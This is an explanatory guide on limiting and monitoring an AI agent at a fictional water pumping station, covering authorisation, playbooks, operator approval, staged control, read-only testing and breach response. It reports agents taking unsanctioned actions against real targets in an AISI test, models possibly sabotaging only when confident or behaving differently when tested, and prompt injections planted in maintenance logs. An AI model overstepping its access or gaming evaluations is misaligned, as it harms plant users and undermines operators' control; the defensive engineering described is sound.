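In the system that Malik and colleagues described in July 2026, agents leave all changes to network devices to reviewed playbooks. An agent's rights also depend on who asked it to work:

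effective rights = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ rights permitted in the current situation

The symbol ∩ means that a right must appear in all three sets. If the user can read and change 400 settings, the agent's role can read 20 of them, and the current incident involves 5 of those 20, the agent can read only those 5. An agent working for a user with broad rights therefore gains no extra rights, which deals with the problem of inherited sessions.

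The system checks each request at five layers: platform membership, the tool, the function, the values in the request, and the circumstances, such as whether an incident is open. For configuration changes, it grants higher rights for at most eight hours, and agents can use them only through a playbook. Production writes need approval from several people, and an agent cannot start that approval process.

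Malik and colleagues acknowledge that their model works only while the user has an active session, which can leave agents unavailable for after-hours incidents. The station's agent has to work all night, so a fixed account with a few read rights suits it better.

The evaluation covers eight months, more than 20 agents, more than 60 playbooks and 123 human users. The system recorded no unauthorised writes, and it detected and blocked an escalation attempt about once every five days. It also wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations, or one or two a day at 450 agent operations a day. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that evaluations should measure false refusals and delay as well as prevented attacks, and this one does. However, the company evaluated its own system, and nobody can count the attempts that the system failed to detect.

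### Whether the handover merely moves the risk

We can learn little about the handover from the absence of unauthorised writes, because playbooks are authorised to write. If an agent chooses the wrong playbook, or the right one for the wrong device, the change still counts as authorised. Playbooks ran 1,474 times during the measurement period. If agents had started every run and chosen wrongly 1% of the time, about 15 wrong changes would have reached the network and the count of unauthorised writes would still be zero. Malik and colleagues give no figure for such mistakes.

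*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes how an agent that lacks a right may still trigger a workflow, approve someone else's access or influence another agent.

Suppose the station had a playbook that switches from pump 2 to pump 1. The table compares an agent that can start the playbook with one that can write to the PLC directly.

| What goes wrong | Agent can write to the PLC | Agent can start the playbook |
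|---|---|---|
| The agent invents a speed of 4 hertz | The pump nearly stops | Nothing happens, because the playbook accepts no speed |
| The agent misdiagnoses a healthy pump | The station switches pumps needlessly | The same |
| Pump 1 is out for repair | The station loses its flow | The same, unless the playbook checks pump 1 first |
| The agent repeats its request every minute | The pumps keep stopping and starting | The same, unless the playbook limits how often it runs |
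| An intruder takes over the agent | The intruder can send any command the account permits | The intruder can run the playbook at a time of their choosing |
| The playbook contains an error | No effect | The error reaches the pumps whenever the playbook runs |

The handover is a substantial gain because it removes the risk of invented values and untested sequences of commands, but much of the remaining risk moves to the decision about when to run the playbook. Whoever writes the playbook can reduce that risk by adding checks, provided the playbook takes its own measurements. If it instead accepts the agent's statement that pump 1 is ready, it can become a confused deputy, a program misled into misusing its own rights. The playbook's account also becomes a more valuable target, so its credential must be stored where the agent can't read it.

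The station's utility wants only monitoring, so the operator should start the playbook and the agent should have no connection to it.

### Controllers that cannot tell users apart

User accounts work only on equipment that supports them, and a basic Modbus PLC does not. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*, the US National Security Agency acknowledged in October 2026 that older plant equipment may not support the security controls used in office IT. When equipment lacks this support, another device has to identify the user before a request reaches the controller.

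For remote access, CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) strongly recommends a jump host, a hardened computer in the buffer network that serves as the only entry point. People log in with more than a password, and the jump host can record their sessions and limit the hours when they can connect. CISA adds that a plant can't enforce read-only remote monitoring without privileged access management, which controls who can use powerful accounts and when.

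A jump host identifies the user, but the PLC still can't identify who sent a request, so the jump host, or a filter behind it, has to block the agent's writes. Otherwise, the agent could control the pumps as an operator can, even though the log would show the agent's own name.

On a local network, a computer's address can partly stand in for an account. The filter could limit the agent's computer to reads while the operator's screen keeps its normal access. But an address is easier to fake than a certificate, and every program on a computer can use that computer's address, so the agent's computer should run nothing else and its network port should accept no other device.

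Leaving a PLC's key switch in the run position can substitute for restricting who may change its program. CISA advised owners of Rockwell controllers to do this after Iran-affiliated attackers disrupted PLCs in several US sectors, according to Automation World's *Iran-Linked Hackers Target U.S. Industrial Control Systems*. The switch doesn't protect setpoints, which operators still need to change while the plant is running, so those need other safeguards.

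Some plants also have a single login that all operators share, because nobody should have to look for a personal password before stopping a pump in an emergency. CISA accepts that existing systems may work this way and suggests a vault, which stores shared passwords and makes them easier to change. The reason for sharing a login doesn't apply to a monitoring agent, which never needs to stop a pump. If the agent's login fails, the utility loses only some readings. The vault should therefore never release the operators' password to the agent.

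CISA also advises against connecting the office and plant login systems. If they are separate and an administrator mistakenly gives the agent's office account too many rights, those rights don't extend to the plant.

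## Handling recommended actions and granting limited control

Suppose the fictional station's agent recommends that the operator stop pump 2 and run pump 1 instead. Pump 2's vibration has risen from 2.8 to 7.4 millimetres per second in nine days, and a bearing is probably failing.

### From the recommendation to a stopped pump

The message should show the readings behind the recommendation, when each was taken, and anything relevant that the agent has no data on. Here the main unknown is the position of the hand valve behind pump 1, which has no position sensor. A conventional program should draw the vibration chart directly from the historian's copy, because a language model can misquote a number. CISA advises operators to ask for clear documentation of how an AI system reached its output. That helps, but a language model's explanation can also be wrong, so the readings matter more.

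Next, the operator asks a technician to hold a portable vibration meter against the bearing for an independent reading. If the meter shows 2.9, the fixed sensor has probably come loose and pump 2 can stay in service. Checking the vibration on the SCADA screen is a weaker test because that value comes from the same sensor, but it would reveal whether someone had altered the copy outside the plant.

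The operator then checks the state of the plant. Suppose the tank holds 1,000 cubic metres, the town uses 80 an hour, and pump 1 alone delivers 100, which is enough. In a heatwave the town might use 130 an hour, and the tank would lose 30 an hour. The 320 cubic metres between the present level of 62% and the 30% minimum would then last less than 11 hours. The agent could therefore be right about the bearing but wrong about when to stop the pump. The technician also confirms that the valve behind pump 1 is open.

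One named operator decides whether to approve the recommended action and records the time, the evidence and the reason. The approval should lapse after perhaps 30 minutes, since the tank level and demand keep changing. If nobody answers the agent's message, the action is not carried out.

To carry out the decision, the operator opens the ordinary SCADA screen, starts pump 1, waits for flow and slows pump 2 to a stop. The agent's message contains no button or link that could perform these steps. *Supervisory Control* (Ahmad, 2026) lists the checks that a power plant's control system makes when an operator issues a command. The system checks that the user has authority over the equipment and that nobody is operating it from another console, and a window asks for confirmation. The system should also block the command if the equipment is under maintenance. An agent with its own connection to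 the controller could bypass checks that exist only in the operator's software.

Finally, the operator confirms that the pump stopped, because the controller's acceptance of the command does not prove it. Ahmad describes breakers that report their position with two signals, normally one on and one off. If the two signals match, the system treats the status as abnormal. At the station, the operator looks for zero motor current on pump 2, flow from pump 1 and steady pressure. The technician who later opens the bearing should record in the maintenance log whether it was worn. Without such records, the utility cannot tell how often the agent is right.

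### Select-before-operate

Power systems often split a command to a breaker into two messages, a method called select-before-operate:

1. The operator's system sends a "select" message that names the breaker and the intended action.
2. The device checks the request, reserves the breaker and replies. Nothing moves yet.
3. The operator's system checks that the reply matches the request.
4. It sends an "operate" message before a time limit expires.
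5. The device checks that this message matches the selection, and moves the breaker.

In DNP3, the remote device sets the time limit, according to AVEVA's *SELECT and OPERATE* (2021). Oracle's *OPC UA Control Over ICCP Devices* describes a version for links between control centres, in which the device's side confirms the selection by returning an agreed number. IEC 61850, a standard for substations, has a version with "enhanced security", in which the device also supervises the resulting status and formally ends each command sequence, according to Schneider Electric's *Controls with Enhanced Security*.

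Select-before-operate catches damaged messages, a wrong breaker number and two operators acting at once. It does not test whether opening the breaker is a good idea. Software can send both the select and operate messages in a fraction of a second, so the method is no substitute for human approval.

A select message does not move a breaker, but it prevents other clients from operating that breaker until the selection ends. A monitoring agent that kept selecting breakers could therefore lock the operator out during a fault. The same rule prevents a utility from having the agent select a breaker and the operator then operate it. AVEVA says its software also pauses polling of a DNP3 device while a selection is pending, which would delay the operator's readings.

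### When human approval fails

An approval step protects the pump only if the operator would notice a bad recommendation. TechTarget's *Balancing automation with human oversight in AI data centers* warns that automation bias, the tendency to accept AI recommendations without enough scrutiny, can delay repairs or make failures worse when the model is wrong.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured the effect in students who monitored gauges during a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually but not always right. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. Students also followed the aid's wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

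Trained operators may do better than students, and running a pump differs from flying a plane, so the percentages don't apply directly. Still, the aid was right most of the time, as a good monitoring agent would be. An operator at the station could make both kinds of error, missing a leak because the agent hadn't mentioned it or stopping a healthy pump because the agent recommended it.

Approval fatigue has a different cause, too many requests. The best evidence comes from hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review by van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of safety alerts. Many overrides were medically justified, so the figures don't measure mistakes, but they do show that people routinely dismiss prompts when most of them need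 no action. Similarly, if nearly all of an agent's requests deserve approval, operators would get into the habit of approving them.

An agent can request more approvals than operators have time to consider carefully. Suppose it proposes a new pump speed every 15 minutes and a proper check takes three minutes. Checking one station's 96 requests a day would take 4.8 hours, and checking ten stations' would take 48 hours, or six people's full eight-hour shifts.

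The most effective remedy is to ask operators for approval less often. ASD's ACSC recommends classifying actions by likely impact and reversibility, and requiring approval where an error would have serious consequences. It adds that the designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. For frequent small changes, tested limits protect the plant better than approval from a tired operator.

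A second reviewer helps only if the two people check different evidence. If each would miss 40% of bad recommendations and their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same bad recommendation 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). But if both read the same misleading summary, that figure could stay close to 40%. One of them should therefore check the equipment directly, for example by inspecting the pump that a recommendation concerns.

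A utility can also measure how well its approvals work. If operators typically approve a request in four seconds, they are not checking the valve. A supervisor can also mix wrong recommendations into exercises on a training simulator, where a mistake can't stop a real pump. Even an operator who catches all 20 wrong recommendations in a test could still have a true miss rate of about one in seven, because someone who misses 14% of them has a 0.86²⁰, or about 5%, chance of catching all 20.

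### Protections that work whatever command arrives

Some bad commands will get past the operator, so the equipment needs protections that don't depend on who sent a command or why.

| Protection | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock | Blocks or stops one unsafe action, as when a float switch cuts the pumps' power before the tank overflows | Every hazard it was not built for |
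| Protective relay | Measures current or voltage and opens a breaker when it detects a fault, often within a fraction of a second | Harmful commands that cause no electrical fault |
| Local control switch | Makes the equipment ignore remote commands while a technician works on it | Everything that happens after someone turns it back to remote |
| Separate safety system | Uses its own sensors, controller and valves or breakers to bring a dangerous process to a safe state | Lost service, because the safe state is often a shutdown |

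None of these would necessarily prevent the station from losing its water supply after a wrong "stop pump 2". Most of them work by stopping equipment, so they offer little protection against a needless stop. That hazard needs a different safeguard, such as a low-level switch in the tank that starts the standby pump without going through the SCADA server.

An interlock can be hardwired or written in software, and Ahmad notes that commands may pass through either kind. A network message can't rewire a float switch, but anyone who can change the PLC's program can remove an interlock written in it. The separation is even less clear in digital relays. The *C60 Breaker Protection System* manual describes a relay that also accepts remote commands to open and close breakers, with a local/remote switch and a function that blocks those commands. An engineer therefore has to check which of the relay's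 functions are reachable over the network.

An agent should have no path to any of these protections, even to adjust their settings, because their value depends on their failing independently of everything else. Suppose wrong commands would overfill the tank once every ten years, and the float switch fails one time in a hundred. The tank would overflow about once in 1,000 years. If an agent could both send the wrong command and disable the switch, one mistake could do both, and the tank might overflow closer to once in ten years.

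Intruders have reached safety systems before. In 2017, attackers used malware, later named Triton, to reprogram safety system controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Some controllers detected a fault and shut the process down, which led to the investigation that uncovered the attack.

A monitoring agent may still need to know that a relay has tripped. The relay can signal this through an output contact wired to the PLC, and the agent can then read it from the historian like any other value. If the agent concludes that a trip setting is too sensitive, its advice should go to the protection engineer, who has the test equipment and the authority to change the setting.

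### Google's move from advice to control

The best-known case of an operator widening an AI system's authority is Google's data-centre cooling. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for fans, pumps and other cooling equipment, and staff decided whether to apply them. The recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

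The operators themselves prompted the move from recommendations to direct control. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that operators had learned useful practices from the recommendations but found applying them took too much effort and supervision. The operators asked whether the system could save as much energy without that work. By August 2018, the AI was directly controlling the cooling in several data centres.

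Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the software chose the one with the lowest predicted use among those that met its safety limits. The data centre's own control system checked the chosen actions against a second set of limits before applying them.

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, including these two layers of checks. The software discarded low-confidence actions. If the software broke a safety limit, control switched automatically to a neutral state, smoothly enough to avoid sudden changes. Operators could also switch from AI control to the conventional rules at any time.

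Google initially kept the AI within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed and accepted smaller savings as a result. The improvement over the historical baseline grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months, and the company planned to widen the range as the technology matured. The 30% and the earlier 40% may not use the same baseline, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the narrower range reduced savings.

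The results from Google's system are good evidence that staged control can work, though they come from the company that built it and cover less than a year. They are much weaker evidence for letting a language-model agent control a pump, because Google's system chose among numerical settings and did not read maintenance notes. Nobody could have manipulated it by planting a sentence in those notes.

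### The record since 2018

DeepMind and Google later tested a similar method in buildings with more variable demand. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes three-month trials at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The AI and the ordinary controller ran the cooling on alternate days. To make the comparison fair, the researchers discarded data from the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

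Much of the work was writing down the limits. The agent had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting conditions. Facility managers could easily tell when a situation was wrong, but had never had to express every rule mathematically. Some rules conflicted, leaving the agent with no permitted action, and others were so tight that the ordinary controller broke them too. A utility's first list of limits for a pump will probably contain mistakes too.

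*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes these trials as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that the industry still cites Google's 40% figure nearly a decade later, although such figures are often hard to compare and may be a poor guide to what another operator would save.

Some newer systems act too fast for a human to approve each step. In March 2026, the software company Phaidra (2026) announced that its AI agent sends temperature setpoints to the liquid-cooling equipment for AI processors. The agent responds to the processors' power use in under ten seconds, while conventional controllers wait three to five minutes for the coolant to warm up. Phaidra, which sells the agent, reports that in tests that included live systems at the cloud company CoreWeave, the agent reduced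 temperature overshoots by 75% to 80% compared with well-tuned conventional controllers. CoreWeave is extending the agent across its liquid-cooled fleet.

Most data-centre operators are still unwilling to let AI control equipment. Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026) asked 613 respondents what they would let a properly trained AI system do. While 71% would let it analyse sensor data or alarms, only 31% would let it control equipment settings such as cooling setpoints, down from 35% in 2025. Just 16% would let it change equipment configurations.

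### A trial that records choices without carrying them out

Suppose the utility also wants an AI system to save electricity by adjusting the speed of pump 2, and has decided an ordinary scheduling program would not be enough. Testing should start in a simulation. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains that the company trained its cooling controller on a simulator because learning on live equipment risked unsafe temperatures. CISA suggests moving from simple tests to more realistic ones that include real control hardware.

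In the next stage, the agent receives live readings but sends no commands. Every 15 minutes it chooses a speed, and a program stores the choice next to the speed that the PLC actually used. The agent still has read-only access because nothing in the plant reads the stored choices. At 96 choices a day, the utility has 8,640 to examine after 90 days.

Suppose none of the 8,640 choices in the trial was dangerous. If the choices were independent, the utility could be about 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous choices was below 0.035% (3 ÷ 8,640). At 35,040 choices a year, that rate would still allow about 12 dangerous ones. The evidence is weaker than this because consecutive choices are usually similar, and a winter trial doesn't test how the agent behaves in a heatwave. A clean record therefore can't replace limits on what the agent may send.

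A recorded trial also can't show what the agent's choices would have done to the plant, because they were never carried out. Luo and colleagues had a related problem with their historical data. The ordinary controller had made many of the same choices throughout, so models trained on its records often ignored the effect of actions and still appeared accurate. ASD's ACSC warns that agents may behave differently under evaluation, and this agent can tell from its readings that the pump never follows its choices.

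For these reasons, the utility needs an intermediate stage in which an operator enters some of the agent's choices by hand. After that, the utility can let the agent control the pump on alternate days, as in the building trials, with someone on site.

Water stored in the tank from one day to the next can distort the comparison. If the town uses 1,920 cubic metres a day and the agent lets the tank fall by 20 percentage points, the pumps deliver only 1,720 that day. The ordinary controller has to deliver 2,120 the next day to refill the tank. The pumps appear to use 19% less electricity under the agent, even if it has saved nothing. Measuring electricity per cubic metre pumped removes most of this error.

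### Criteria for granting and withdrawing control

The utility should set its criteria before the trial, when nobody has a result to defend. The criteria should measure what happens in the plant. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that researchers rarely connect the accuracy of a prediction to the energy it saves. The thresholds below are examples for the station.

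| Measure | Needed to grant control | Reason to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per cubic metre pumped | At least 5% below ordinary control | Less than 2% below over three months |
| Tank level | No more time outside 30% to 80% than under ordinary control | Any excursion that the agent's choices helped to cause |
| Requests outside the limits | None in the last 90 days | Three in a week, even if the filter refused them all |
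| Operator interventions | Fewer than one a week | More than three in a week |
| Model, prompt and tools | Unchanged since the trial began | Any change, until the agent passes a new trial |

The first grant of control should cover only one pump, within the limits on speed and rate of change that the filter enforces. Luo and colleagues didn't let their agent decide the order in which the chillers start, because the effects lasted for weeks and the agent couldn't plan that far ahead. At the station, the PLC and the operator should likewise keep control of starting and stopping pumps. Krans and Idzikowski expect early deployments to cover narrow processes where the models are reliable and errors have limited consequences.

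The PLC must be able to return to ordinary control without any action by the agent. It should discard the pump speed the agent requested when the tank level leaves its permitted range, when an operator presses a button, or when 20 minutes pass without a valid request. It should then change the speed gradually to avoid a pressure surge. The utility should test this every month by disconnecting the agent while both pumps are available.

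Taking control away from the agent should be easier than granting it. Any operator on shift should be able to do it without asking permission or proving a fault, while restoring control requires approval from the people who approved the original grant. The operator should withdraw control by removing the write permission at the filter, because telling the agent to stop would leave the permission in place. If a supplier provides the agent, the contract should guarantee the operator's right to withdraw control. CISA advises owners to specify when AI features can be switched off and to keep that control with the operator.

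### Whether success weakens caution

Critics of staged control can argue that each successful step makes the next one too easy to justify. Operators widen an agent's limits after a year without an incident, although that year provides little evidence of how the agent would behave outside the old limits. Google's case partly fits this pattern. Its data-centre chief, Joe Kava, told MIT Technology Review that managers trusted the earlier recommendation system and had few concerns about delegating more to its successor. But people had checked the earlier system's output, so its record couldn't show how safe it would be without those checks.

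When an agent works well, operators may also reduce their safety margin. Operators of liquid-cooled data centres often keep the coolant colder than necessary, which gives them time to react to a sudden rise in heat. Phaidra promotes its agent partly as a way to save energy by running the water warmer. The saving is real, but if the agent fails, the conventional controller takes over with less time to respond. Similarly, pumping station operators who came to rely on an agent might keep their tank at 35% instead of 60%. If the agent failed, ordinary control would still resume automatically, but the town would have far less water in reserve.

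One argument for granting limited control is that careful operators should want trust to be based on measured results. Refusing every step also wastes energy and leaves people with approvals they don't have time to make properly. Nor do operators always become less cautious. In Uptime Institute's survey, the share who would not let AI make any operational decisions rose from 6% to 9% in a year. The report links operators' lower expectations of AI to repeated reports of errors, though few operators have used AI built for data centres.

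The reply is convincing only if the utility treats each extension as a new decision. Good results between 30 and 45 hertz justify continuing in that range, but a wider range needs its own trial. So does any plan to lower the tank's reserve, remove a float switch or stop practising manual operation, because the agent earned its record with those protections in place.

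## Testing that access is read-only and watching for breaches

Before the agent goes into service, an acceptance test checks whether any command from the agent can reach the equipment. After that, monitoring has to catch any change that lets a command through. Suppose the fictional station's agent reads the PLC over Modbus, through a filter meant to permit only function codes 1 to 4.

### The acceptance test

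The test tries to stop pumps, so it should run on a copy of the station. The copy needs the same PLC model, firmware, program, filter settings and agent software as the real station. A computer can simulate the pumps and tank, as in the test rig that Zhou and colleagues built around real PLCs. CISA notes that virtual controllers can speed up testing when physical effects don't matter. But a virtual PLC may lack codes that the manufacturer added to the real one, so the final run needs real hardware.

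The copy should not be connected to the internet or the working plant. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes AISI's account of a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which agents had live internet access. Across 122 attempts, AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action, and the agents targeted real people and organisations. AISI knew of no resulting harm.

The test has five steps:

1. **Confirm the inventory of connections.** An engineer records a week of traffic from the agent's computer at the real station, then scans the copy from the same position. Any address that answers but isn't on the inventory is a failure.
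2. **Send every type of request from the agent's position.** A script does this, using the agent's computer and account, because the agent might never try most of the requests. The script also tries to reach the PLC without going through the filter.
3. **Check at the controller that nothing changed.** The engineer compares the PLC's program, setpoints and modes with a copy saved before the test, over a connection that the agent doesn't use.
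4. **Repeat with misleading text in the plant data.** This time the agent itself runs, and the maintenance log and tag descriptions contain prompt injections, such as a note claiming that the supervisor has approved a new setpoint.
5. **Repeat with a failed or restarted filter.** The script keeps sending forbidden requests while the engineer cuts the filter's power and restarts it.

An error reply does not prove that the filter blocked a request. According to Modbus-IDA, a device checks the request's code, then its address, then its values, and returns an error if any of them is invalid. If the filter lets through a write to an address that doesn't exist, the PLC returns an error, and the engineer may wrongly record that the filter blocked the write. The script should therefore write to real addresses, using values that differ from the current ones. A recorder between the filter and the PLC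 should capture everything that gets past the filter, including any write that the PLC's program overwrites a few milliseconds later.

A test can also pass only because someone has unplugged a cable, which makes every request fail. A permitted read should succeed at the start and end of each step to show that the connection works. The engineer should also change one setpoint from the operator's screen and confirm that both the recorder and the comparison detect it.

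The restart matters because some firewalls can let all traffic through when they lose power. Cisco's *Configure automatic hardware bypass for power failure (ISA 3000)* describes this option on an industrial firewall and warns that no firewall functions are in place while it is active. Fortinet's *Fail-to-wire for power loss/reboots* describes a similar option on a web firewall that also applies during reboots. Owners may want it where an interruption would be worse than a temporary loss of protection. An interruption to the agent's connection would lose only some readings, so the option should be off there. The script should send several requests a second during the restart, because traffic could pass unfiltered for only a short time before the filter loads its rules.

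Once the copy passes, the engineer checks that the real filter has the same settings as the tested one. With an operator standing by, the engineer then tries one harmless write at the real station, to a register that the PLC's program doesn't use.

### Testing every code and sampling a model

Modbus has only 127 possible request codes. The one-byte field can also hold zero, which is invalid, and 128 to 255, which devices use for error replies, according to the Modbus Organization's *MODBUS APPLICATION PROTOCOL SPECIFICATION V1.1b3* (2012). A script can send all 256 values within seconds, and it can also combine every request code with every address:

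127 × 65,536 = 8,323,072 requests

At 100 requests a second, this takes about 23 hours.

Even these requests don't cover every possible message. Codes 8 and 43 have sub-codes that need their own tests, as do malformed requests and requests split across network packets. Write requests also carry values, but a read-only filter can refuse a write without considering its value, and an engineer can read the filter's rules to confirm that it does. The rules are fixed, so a request refused today should be refused tomorrow. A filter that allows some writes is harder to test, because limits on rates and running totals make its decisions depend on earlier requests.

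No one can list every input to a language model in this way, and its output varies from run to run. An engineer can only run the agent many times and count how often it attempts something forbidden.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the engineer runs 300 trials of the agent's hourly bearing check, each with different stored data and a cleared memory. The agent never attempts a write, not even one that the filter would have refused. If the true rate of forbidden attempts were 1% per check, the chance of 300 clean trials would be:

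(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

Higher rates would make a clean result even less likely, so the engineer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. A shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials, here 3 ÷ 300 = 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have seen no case of a particular complication in a series of more than 30 patients.

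A limit of 1% is not very reassuring, because the agent makes 8,760 hourly checks a year and a rate just under 1% would mean about 87 forbidden attempts. To lower the limit to one attempt a year, the engineer would need 3 × 8,760 = 26,280 clean trials. The trials would also have to differ enough to count as independent.

The calculation gives no assurance against an attacker, because it holds only if the trials resemble what the agent will encounter in service. If one planted sentence in 10,000 would make the agent attempt a write, an engineer who tries 300 sentences at random has a 97% chance of missing all the harmful ones. An attacker can search for a harmful sentence on a similar model elsewhere and then use only that one, which could make the agent attempt a write close to 100% of the time.

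The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse a competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model. In separate work, CAISI recommends that testers adapt attacks to each new system and try each attack more than once. An attack that works one time in 50 will usually fail in a single test, but someone who can try it 100 times has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

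A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. AISI warns that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its tests might not catch this. Realistic tests reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test records that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use, but still lists awareness of testing as a limitation. At the station, the engineer can use realistic tag names and readings that respond plausibly to the pumps. CISA advises against exposing production data in test systems, so altered recordings are safer than exact copies.

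Trials like these can be used to compare agents and notice when a new version attempts more writes than the last, but only testing the path between the agent and the pumps can provide evidence that the pumps are safe.

### Recording every write

A passive network sensor receives a copy of the plant's traffic and reports its contents, but sends nothing to the equipment. The copy comes from a network switch or a tap, a device that duplicates the signal on a cable. At the station, the best place for the sensor is next to the PLC, because a sensor on the office side would detect the agent's requests but miss a write that another program sent on the agent's behalf.

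The sensor should report every write, including those from approved computers. *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (Powell, Pease and colleagues, 2026), a draft NIST guide, shows why with a simulated attack on a small factory. The attacker uses an employee's stolen login on the engineering workstation to change which product a conveyor makes. The new value is valid, and the PLC's program stays the same.

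Each day the operator finds rejected parts on the floor, and managers blame the operator, who receives a written warning for repeated mistakes. When an engineer asks the security team to check its alerts, nothing looks obviously suspicious. On the fifth day, an alarm that the engineer set for connections to the conveyor's PLC catches the attacker. These events show how a permitted value from a familiar computer can escape notice, but they are scripted, so they don't show how long a real team would take to catch the attacker.

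Some changes never cross the network that the sensor monitors. A technician can change a setting on a drive's keypad, and an old device may receive commands over a separate serial cable. The historian can reveal these changes if it records setpoints and modes as well as measurements. If a setpoint changes without a recorded write, either someone changed it locally or the sensor has a blind spot.

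The agent must not be able to alter evidence of a breach. ASD's ACSC recommends isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person reviews it. The station's sensor and filter can send their records to a separate server where the agent has no account. CISA adds that logs should identify the AI separately from ordinary users and machines, and record the time, inputs and outputs of its work.

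An engineer can compare several independent logs to look for discrepancies. If the software that is supposed to carry out the agent's tool calls records 1,000 requests in a day and the filter records 1,003, three requests may have bypassed that software. The clocks on the two systems need to agree, or the engineer will waste time on differences caused only by timing.

Somebody also has to look at the evidence promptly. The agents in AISI's July incident were active between 25 and 28 July. Cyber Daily's *Oh no, not again* (2026) reports that AISI began investigating within an hour of discovering the activity, but the discovery may have come days after the first action.

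### Matching a week's writes to approved changes

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. Its *Detection of Unauthorized Command Message* (2025, revised October 2026) suggests raising an alert only when a command can't be attributed to an authorised source for that equipment and function, and also either falls outside an approved maintenance window or lacks a matching change record. Requiring both conditions keeps false alarms down on a large network, but the rule could miss an unapproved write that appears to come from an authorised workstation, as in the factory attack. A small station has few enough writes to check every one without a matching change record, whatever its source.

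Imagine that the station's sensor records 1,240 writes in a week. Of these, 1,008 are signals that the SCADA server sends the PLC every ten minutes to show that it is still running. Another 188 match commands that operators entered under their own logins, and 40 match approved maintenance work, which leaves four writes unaccounted for.

A write should count as approved only if its source, tag, value and time all match the approved work. If approved work on pump 2 runs from 14:00 to 16:00, a rule that checks only the time would also accept a change to the tank's level setpoint at 15:00. An engineer should also check a few matched writes by hand each week to catch any that the rule wrongly accepted.

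For the four others, the operator first checks that the plant's current settings are safe, before anyone looks for an explanation. The engineer then investigates each write:

| Unmatched write | What the engineer finds | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 16:40: a drive setting on pump 2 changes | The contractor's approved work overran by 40 minutes, and the contractor confirms the value | A supervisor checks the setting and records a late approval |
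| Wednesday 09:12: a second command to start pump 1, one second after the first | The operator pressed once, and the server repeated the command after a lost reply | The engineer closes the case and checks the network for faults |
| Friday 06:05: pump 1 changes from manual to automatic | The SCADA server restored an old setting after a restart | The operator confirms that nobody is working on the pump and returns it to manual, and the engineer corrects the server's start-up settings |
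| Saturday 03:14: the level setpoint falls from 60% to 35% | The write came from the filter's address, and only the agent uses the filter | The utility treats it as a breach |

As with any claimed approval, the explanation should come from a person or record that the source of the write could not have influenced.

The 99.7% match rate doesn't measure safety, because one bad write matters more than a thousand good ones. No attacker caused Friday's write, but it could have started a pump that a technician was working on.

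The operator also shouldn't have to wait for a weekly review to learn of the Saturday write. No legitimate write can come through the agent's filter, so the sensor should alert the operator as soon as it detects any write there. This alert doesn't depend on an estimate, unlike the failure predictions that produced hundreds of false alarms a year, and there are normally no writes to trigger it.

### Responding to a breach

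The operator records the wrong setpoint, restores it to 60% and checks the tank and pumps. Staff then cut the agent off. The safest way is to block it at the plant's firewall, using a rule they have prepared and tested in advance, because the filter that let the write through may be faulty. They revoke the agent's credential and end its open sessions, which may otherwise stay active. They also have to stop any script or playbook that acts on the agent's output.

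Disconnecting the agent should not affect the operator's screen, the alarms or the historian. The utility can confirm this by disconnecting it for a day during normal operation. Powell and colleagues demonstrate a similar precaution in a scenario where staff disconnect a compromised historian while a cloud copy stays in service. ASD's ACSC recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Automatic action is less risky for a monitoring agent than elsewhere in a plant, because cutting off the agent doesn't stop any pumps.

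If the SCADA server may also be compromised, staff can't rely on what it displays. They should go to the station, read the tank's level from a gauge that doesn't depend on the server, and compare it with the displayed value. If the two differ, or the server might still send commands, staff set the pumps to local control and run them by hand. In the factory scenario, the operator isolates the production equipment from the wider network and runs it from its local screens.

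The amount of water in the tank determines how quickly staff have to arrive. If the pumps stop when the tank is 62% full, the town's normal water use will lower it to the 30% minimum in four hours.

Preserving records comes before repairs, because a restart can erase a computer's memory and a factory reset erases the state of a PLC. Powell and colleagues have staff take snapshots of affected virtual machines. At the station, staff should save:

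- the network recording and the logs from the filter, the SCADA server and the historian
- the agent's prompts, tool calls, stored memory and exact model version
- the text the agent read before the write, including maintenance notes
- the PLC's program and settings as staff found them

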